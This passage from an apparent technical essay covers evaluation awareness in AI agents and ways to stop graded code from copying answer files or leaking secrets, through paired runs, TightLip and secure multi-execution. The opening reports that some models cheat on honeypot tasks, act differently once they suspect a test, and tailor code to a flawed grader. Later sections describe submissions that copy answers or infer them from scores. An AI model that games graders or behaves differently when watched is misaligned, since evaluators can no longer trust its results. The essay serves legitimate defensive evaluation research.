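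*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models did worse in tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In an experiment, only telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose improved results substantially and naming a wrong one made them substantially worse. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

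Some early evidence about cheating itself comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. peralice took a honeypot, a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, and added one line to its prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

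This may not contradict OpenAI's result. The added line mentions behaviour, so it hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they don't show that Fable 5.2 stops cheating whenever it is tested. On an ordinary coding benchmark task with a flawed grader, the model still did much of its work outside the part the grader measured and tailored its code to the test set.

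These figures depend on what models write in their reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to six open models. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't establish that they act on it.

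### Measuring how recognisable an altered file is

A tester can measure altered files in a similar way. Show a judge, either a person or a language model, a true file and an altered one in random order, and ask which is altered. Repeat this with many different pairs. If the judge is right in a share a of them, the judge's advantage over guessing is

advantage = 2a − 1.

A judge who guesses every time has an expected advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. If the judge recognises the altered file in a share s of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the judge's accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/2, so the advantage, 2a − 1, equals s. An AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to an advantage of 0.4.

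Suppose a judge picks the right file in 55 of 100 pairs, an advantage of 0.10. The standard error of a is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 45% to 65%, and for the advantage from about −0.10 to 0.30. Someone who only guesses would get 55 or more right about 18% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no ability to recognise the files, but also with recognising almost a third of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.10 at the 5% level, the tester would need about 780 pairs.

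Even an advantage of 0.30 would do little to protect the lookup program, which would still change about three quarters of its decisions.

The result applies only to the judge the tester used, so the judge should be at least as capable as the agent and have access to everything the submission can read, including metadata. Comparing two files side by side is easier than the submission's task, which is to detect from one file alone whether it has been altered.

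A judge may also identify the altered file by solving the task. For example, anyone who computes the running totals of 3, 1, 4 gets 3, 4, 8 and can tell that 3, 4, 9 is wrong. To check whether the judge is relying on this or on signs of tampering, the tester can repeat the comparison without showing the judge the task inputs. If accuracy falls to about half, the file looks normal, and the judge was recognising wrong answers by computing or checking them. A submission that computes the answers doesn't need the file, but one that only checks them may still save time by copying from it.

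## Secrets, paired runs and secure multi-execution

Generated code also handles secrets other than answers, such as passwords, customers' personal data and API keys (strings that identify a program to an online service). A tester can look for leaks with the same paired runs by changing the secret instead of the answer file. But a program may need its API key to work, whereas a submission never needs the answer file, so changing the key can change the program's behaviour even if nothing leaks.

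### When the program needs the secret

Suppose an agent has written this program, which shows the weather forecast for Oslo:

```python
key = read_key()
forecast = ask_server("Oslo", key)
print(forecast)
write_log("key starts with " + key[:4])
```

The last line leaks part of the key to a log that many people can read. The tester runs the program with the real key and then with a false one:

| Key | Server | Screen | Log |
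|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Rain | key starts with 7f3a |
| False | Real | Invalid key | key starts with b20c |
| False | Stand-in | Rain | key starts with b20c |

With the real server, the screen changes because the server rejects the false key. It would change the same way if the program had no last line, so a tester who relied on this difference would raise a false alarm. A stand-in server prevents this by accepting either key and returning the reply the tester recorded in the first run, so only the log differs.

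The request to the server also differs, because it contains the key. The tester therefore has to list the places where the key may go, here one field in requests to one server, and ignore differences only there. The rest of the request must still match, because otherwise a program could hide a customer's phone number in the city field.

If the tester can't record the replies in advance, a proxy between the program and the real server can replace the false key with the real one before passing the request on. The tester can then use a different false key in each run without giving the real key to untrusted code. Live replies may vary, though, so this set-up needs repeat runs.

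Some programs use a key without sending it. If a program signs its requests with the key, the proxy has to sign them again with the real key. If the key decrypts a local file, the tester has to encrypt the same contents with each false key, or the altered run will fail for a reason unrelated to any leak.

Even a real flow of private data may be harmless. *LeakDoctor* (Wang, Continella and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,095 known cases in which Android apps disclosed private data. Its tool classified 71.9% of these as serving the app's own functions, as when a map app sends the user's location to fetch a map. That leaves about 590 cases for a person to review. A paired run can show that private data affect what an app sends, but someone still has to decide whether the app should send them.

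False data can also break functions that the user wants. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (2011) describes a version of Android that gives apps made-up data in place of private data and blocks some transmissions. To find out what this broke, the researchers ran 50 apps with and without these controls and automatically compared screenshots. This is also a paired run, but a difference between the screenshots indicates a side effect of the protection, not a leak.

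### TightLip

The paired runs in earlier sections took place before anyone relied on the program. In *TightLip*, Yumerefendi, Mickle and Cox (2007) built paired runs into the Linux kernel so that the runs happen while a program is in use. They wanted to stop accidental leaks, such as when users of file-sharing programs unknowingly shared their email inboxes.

TightLip does nothing until a program tries to read a file marked as sensitive. Then it proceeds as follows:

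1. The kernel makes a copy of the running program, which Yumerefendi and colleagues call a doppelganger.
2. The original receives the real file, and the doppelganger receives a scrubbed version. For an email file, this version has the same size and format, but the names, subjects and text are blanked out.
3. Both continue in parallel, and the kernel compares their system calls and the arguments of those calls.
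4. If both make the same call with the same arguments, the kernel carries it out once and gives both the result.
5. If they try to write different data to a local file or to another program, the kernel lets the original write and marks the destination as sensitive. Any program that reads from it gets a doppelganger of its own.
6. If they try to send different data to an untrusted computer, the kernel applies a policy. It can allow the message, block it, stop the program, send the doppelganger's version, or replace the original with the doppelganger.

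TightLip gives both copies of the program the same clock times and network data to avoid other differences between them, which is the same purpose the stand-in server has. The comparison also works on encrypted data. When a user transfers a sensitive file over an encrypted connection, each copy encrypts its own version of the file, and the two results differ.

Yumerefendi and colleagues measured the slowdown with three file servers. Transfers took at most 5% longer with the web server Apache, and mostly no more than 10% longer with the encrypted connection. The largest slowdown was 30%, for fetching a 1-kilobyte file from a network file server. By comparison, a tool that tracked sensitive data through every instruction had slowed Apache by a factor of about 25 for files of that size.

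These servers suit the method because they copy a file's contents without interpreting them. In the tests, the original and the doppelganger never diverged before they wrote to the network. If a program makes decisions based on the secret, the doppelganger may take a different path, and its later calls then no longer show what the original would have done without the secret. TightLip then has to treat everything the original writes as sensitive, which causes false alarms.

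A badly formatted scrubbed file can also crash the doppelganger. TightLip misses some leaks because the scrubbed value happens to give the same output as the real one. For example, a program might reveal only whether a secret number is odd. If the real number is 7 and the scrubbed one is 3, both copies output "odd". A random replacement would miss this leak half the time, and TightLip makes just one comparison while the program is running.

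### Privacy Oracle and paired networks

In *Privacy oracle*, Jung, Sheth and colleagues (2008) instead tested applications before use. Their system runs an application, restores the machine to its earlier state, and runs the application again with different input. It then compares the network traffic from the two runs. The traffic rarely lines up byte for byte, so the system matches corresponding parts with alignment methods that biologists use to compare genetic sequences.

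Croft and Caesar (2011), in *Towards Practical Avoidance of Information Leakage in Enterprise Networks*, point out that this system can't stop a leak as it happens and that its comparison is very sensitive to the order in which packets arrive. The first weakness matters little to someone who tests generated code before running it with real secrets. The second matters more, because packet order can change between two identical runs. Agrigento, the later tool for Android apps, dealt with this kind of problem by first learning an app's normal variation.

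Croft and Caesar's design extends TightLip's approach to a company's whole network. When a program reads a sensitive file, its machine starts a "shadow" copy of the program, which gets random data of the same size instead. If the program sends a message to another machine on the network, the message carries both the original's version and the shadow's, and the receiving machine passes each to the matching copy of the receiving program. If the versions differ when a message is about to leave the network, only the shadow's version goes out.

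They give an example of why both versions of a message must be sent. Program A reads a secret file containing 11 and sends 110 to program B, which publishes the length of whatever it receives. A's shadow copy reads 00 and sends 00. B's two copies produce the lengths 3 and 2, and the difference reveals the leak. If A's machine sent only 110 and B's machine scrubbed it again to get 000, both copies of B would report 3, and the secret length would leave the network undetected. For the same reason, someone testing several connected programs should change a secret at its source and let each program pass its own output to the next.

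Croft and Caesar also found a way to exploit TightLip's response to a leak. If the kernel stops any program whose copies diverge, an attacker can write a program that diverges only for certain secrets, then see whether it gets stopped. Their design lets both copies continue on different paths and makes them wait for each other only at calls such as reading the clock. A tester's verdict can leak information the same way if the code's author learns the verdict, so the real secret shouldn't be one of the test values.

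Croft and Caesar report no measurements of overhead. They calculate that traffic inside the network would at most double as long as the copies didn't diverge, but could grow further if the shadow sent extra data. They also hoped to reduce false alarms by making programs deterministic. The systems available for that in 2011 slowed programs by a factor of 1.1 to 10.

### Secure multi-execution, rule by rule

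TightLip and the paired networks watch for a difference and then act on it. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, removed the need to look for one. Their method gives every input and output a secrecy level, such as "public" or "secret", and runs the program once for each level. Special rules apply whenever a run tries to read or write:

| Operation | Run at the same level | Run at a lower level | Run at a higher level |
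|---|---|---|---|
| Read an input | Reads it | Gets a dummy value | Waits for the run at the input's level to read it, then uses the same value |
| Write an output | Writes it | Skips the operation | Skips the operation |

Waiting avoids repeated side effects. If a program prompts the user with "Are you sure?", the prompt appears once, in the public run, and the secret run reuses the answer.

Here is a three-line version of the leaking program, in which the log is public and the connection to the server is secret:

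```python
key = read_key()
write_log("key starts with " + key[:4])
send_to_server(key)
```

If the real key is 7f3a91 and the dummy value is 000000, the two runs go like this:

| Line | Public run | Secret run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `key` is 000000 | `key` is 7f3a91 |
| 2 | Writes "key starts with 0000" | Skips the log |
| 3 | Skips the server | Sends 7f3a91 |

The server receives the real key and the log receives four zeros, even if nobody suspected a leak.

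### What the method guarantees

Devriese and Piessens proved two results for a simple deterministic language. The first is soundness, which means that every program run this way satisfies noninterference. Only the public run writes public outputs, and it never receives a secret, so no public output can depend on one. This covers indirect leaks like the one in `branch`, because the public run evaluates every condition with dummy values in place of secrets.

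The other result is transparency, which they call precision. If a program already satisfies noninterference and finishes, secure multi-execution doesn't change what it writes to any output channel. The secret run receives all the real inputs, so it writes the same secret outputs as an ordinary run. The public run receives dummy secrets, but because the program satisfies noninterference, these lead to the same public outputs as the real ones. The proof requires the stricter definition of noninterference, under which secrets can't affect whether the program finishes, because otherwise the public run might hang on a dummy value.

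Transparency applies to each channel separately. If a program writes a secret message and then a public one, the public message may now appear first.

A program that violates noninterference may behave oddly under secure multi-execution. Suppose it prompts the user for public input only if its secret differs from the dummy value. The public run gets the dummy value and never prompts, so the secret run waits forever for the input. Dummy values can also crash a program that expects, for example, a valid date.

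### The cost of each extra level

Secure multi-execution needs an extra run for each additional secrecy level. Devriese and Piessens measured the overhead for two levels with Firefox's JavaScript engine, using seven standard benchmark programs on a two-core computer. Running the levels one after the other at least doubled the time but needed little extra memory. Running both at once took 2–25% longer and used 50–100% more memory.

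In an eighth program, which the researchers wrote themselves, secure multi-execution was faster than a normal run. This program spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, each with an artificial delay of 10 milliseconds. With two runs in parallel, each run had to wait for only half of the inputs and outputs.

The number of levels can grow very quickly. If several people each own a secret, each group of them may need its own level for information that depends on exactly that group's secrets. Ten people form 1,024 groups (counting the empty one), and 20 form more than a million.

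Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, proved that this growth is unavoidable. If a method treats the program as a black box, makes every program secure, and leaves secure programs unchanged, the time it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of people. The proof uses a program that behaves differently for just one group's data. A method that tries only some of the groups may miss that group, and then it can't distinguish the program from a secure one.

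They also answered an open question by showing that a transparent method exists for the weaker definition of noninterference that ignores whether a program finishes, although it too is inefficient. Every secure, transparent method, even one that analyses the source code, has an equivalent that runs the program several times, with at most a polynomial difference in speed. Algehed and Flanagan conjectured that no efficient method exists at all.

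These results matter for systems with many users who don't trust each other, but grading needs only two levels, one for the task inputs and one for the answers. Algehed and Flanagan list software testing and systems with few levels among the cases where running a program several times remains practical.

### Leaks through time and endless runs

The public run never sees a secret, but it may share a computer with a run that does. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf (2011), in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, analysed what it can learn from this. The result depends on how the computer divides its time between the runs. For one public and one secret run on a single processor core, the main options are:

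| Schedule | Can secrets affect the public run's timing in steps? | Can they affect its timing by the clock? | Can the public run block the secret one forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the public run, then start the secret one | No | No | Yes |
| Take turns, skipping a run that has finished | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take turns, with idle turns for a run that has finished | No | Yes | No |

If the computer skips finished runs, the public run speeds up as soon as the secret run ends, which reveals how long the secret run took. Leaving the finished run's turns idle prevents this. But the secret run can still push the public run's data out of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, so that the public run takes longer in real time. It can also use up so much memory that the public run crashes.

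Finishing the public run first closes all these routes, but if that run never ends, the secret one never starts. Devriese and Piessens used this order in their proof and claimed it worked for any set of levels. Kashyap and colleagues showed that the claim fails when neither of two levels is allowed to see the other's data. For example, an army level and a navy level might both be secret, with neither allowed to learn from the other. If the army's run goes first, the navy can learn something about the army's secrets from how long it has to wait.

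Kashyap and colleagues proposed a schedule in which each run starts only after the runs at all lower levels have finished, and levels that may not learn from each other take fixed turns. This removes timing leaks between such levels if the observer measures time in steps, but cache effects could still leak information to an observer who measures real time. A run that never finishes can still block the levels above it.

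For a grader that measures speed, the safest arrangement is for the submission's answer-free run to finish before any process that uses the answers starts on the same machine.

### Letting some information through

The weather program causes a problem for secure multi-execution as well as for testing. Its four-line version prints a forecast that it can get only by sending the key. For Devriese and Piessens, an operation that both sends something and returns a result counts as an input. The forecast request carries the key, so it has to be a secret input, and the public run therefore receives and prints a dummy forecast.

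Strictly, this is correct, because the printed forecast reveals that the key was valid. But the user wants to see the weather. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2013), in *Secure Multi-Execution*, added declassification, the permitted release of part of a secret, to solve problems like this. The program marks the point where it releases a value:

```python
key = read_key()
forecast = declassify(ask_server("Oslo", key))
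print(forecast)
write_log("key starts with " + key[:4])
```

At the marked line, the secret run contacts the server and passes "Rain" to the public run, which prints it. The log still gets four zeros, because the program never released the key. The secret run needs to stay ahead, because if the public run reaches the marked line before the secret run has a value ready, the public run continues with a dummy value.

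The fact that a release happens can also reveal information about a secret, for instance if the program releases a value only when a secret number is even. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld therefore assign separate levels to the existence of a message and to its content. The released value may come from the secret, but whether it is released must depend only on public information. Kashyap and colleagues note that releasing a value still reveals information about how long it took to compute.

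The policy specifies which levels may release information to which others, but not which values they may release. If it allows releases from secret to public, an agent that writes the program could mark the key itself for release, by mistake or on purpose. Whoever runs the code should therefore review every marked release, or put the marks in a trusted library that the agent can't edit.

### Turning prevention back into detection

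Secure multi-execution doesn't report whether it changed anything. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list this among its disadvantages, because an attack can go unnoticed and a useful program can lose a function without explanation. An attentive reader who saw "key starts with 0000" in the log might guess that the key was a dummy value, but a dummy forecast of "Sun" would look normal.

They solved this by keeping the public outputs that the secret run would otherwise skip and comparing them with those of the public run. In the three-line example, the secret run would have written "key starts with 7f3a", and the public run writes "key starts with 0000". The mismatch is evidence of a leak, and the two sets of inputs form a counterexample to noninterference that anyone can rerun. Each run waits for the other at every public operation so that the outputs can be compared, which also keeps all messages in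 their original order.

The comparison is a paired-run test in which the dummy value serves as the altered secret, so it has the test's weaknesses. A leak of whether a number is odd stays hidden when the real number and the dummy are both even. Waiting also needs a time limit, which can cause false alarms. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld give the example of a program that counts down from a secret number to zero and then writes a public 0. With a dummy value of 0 and a limit of 100 steps, their method behaves like this:

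| Secret number | What the secret run does | Reported leak? | Is the report right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writes 0 after a short wait | No | This pair shows no leak |
| −1 | Counts down forever | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | Would write 0, but too late | Yes | No, unless running time counts as output |

The waiting also weakens the protection. The public run now pauses for up to 100 steps depending on what the secret run does, so its timing can reveal something about the secret.

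A paired-run test can show that a program uses a secret, and changing one part of the secret at a time can show which part matters. But the test does nothing about dependences it fails to trigger, whereas secure multi-execution blocks those too. For example, random altered runs would almost never expose the submission that copies the answer file only if the file's first number is 1,905,418,207. Under secure multi-execution, a run that never receives the true file can't copy from it.

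### Grading with a dummy answer file

In grading, the answer file is secret and the submission's output is public. Under secure multi-execution, the public run of the submission would receive a dummy answer file and produce the output. The secret run would be unnecessary because the submission has no secret outputs, so the tester can run the submission just once, with the dummy file. A separate process with access to the true answers then grades the output.

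This amounts to withholding the answer file, and it takes no more work than ordinary grading. It works only if the dummy replaces every copy of the answers. METR's kernel would still find the correct result if the grader kept it in the same process, so the grader should load the true answers only after the submission has finished.

The choice of dummy file doesn't affect an honest submission's score, as long as the file has a valid format and doesn't crash programs like `discard`. It can greatly change the score of a submission that uses the answers. The lookup program from ProbabilityBench scored 83.8% with no file and 0% with flipped labels, and a dummy file that lists "no default" for every company would give it about 79%. None of these scores benefits from the true labels, but only the 83.8% measures the program's own rule for predicting defaults. To find out what a submission can do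 without the answers, a tester might therefore run it once with no file and once with a valid dummy, and investigate any difference.

Withholding the file at run time doesn't help if the agent has already pasted answers into the code, so the agent must also be given a dummy file while it writes the code. Reporting the score declassifies some information about the true answers, so an agent that is allowed to submit many times can use its scores to work some of them out.

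### When testing is still worth doing

If a tester can withhold the answers completely, the score is protected whether or not the submission tries to copy them. Paired runs are still useful for checking that the submission has no access to the answers. The tester leaves the submission's dummy file unchanged, changes the true answers in the marking process, and runs everything again. The submission's output should stay the same. If it changes by more than it does in a repeat run with the same answers, some copy of the answers is still reaching the submission.

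Paired runs are also needed to study cheating. A grader that always withholds the answer file can show that a submission scored 83.8%, but not that it would have copied 500 labels if the file had been available. To find that out, the tester can save the output of the scored run, then run the same submission with the true file in an isolated copy of the grader. This takes one extra run, which doesn't count towards the score. The tester can also check old results if someone kept the submissions. Rerunning a submission with a dummy file gives a corrected score, and comparing the new output with the original shows whether the answers affected the original.

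Secrets can't be withheld from programs that need them, such as the weather program, which can't fetch a forecast without a working key. Secure multi-execution could protect the key on every run, but someone would have to assign a level to each input and output and mark the permitted releases, and the program would have to run twice each time. A developer can instead run a paired test once, with two false keys and a stand-in server, before giving the program a real key. The test can lead the developer to the line that writes to the log. Removing that line fixes the leak without adding work to later runs, although the test would have to be repeated whenever an agent changes the code.

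The stakes should determine whether a test with a few false keys is enough. Such a test will catch a careless log message, which appears in every run, but it could easily miss code that sends the key away only on a certain date. For code from an untrusted agent, a proxy that permanently holds the real key is safer. The program then runs with a false key in everyday use as well as in tests, so any key it leaks is useless outside the proxy.
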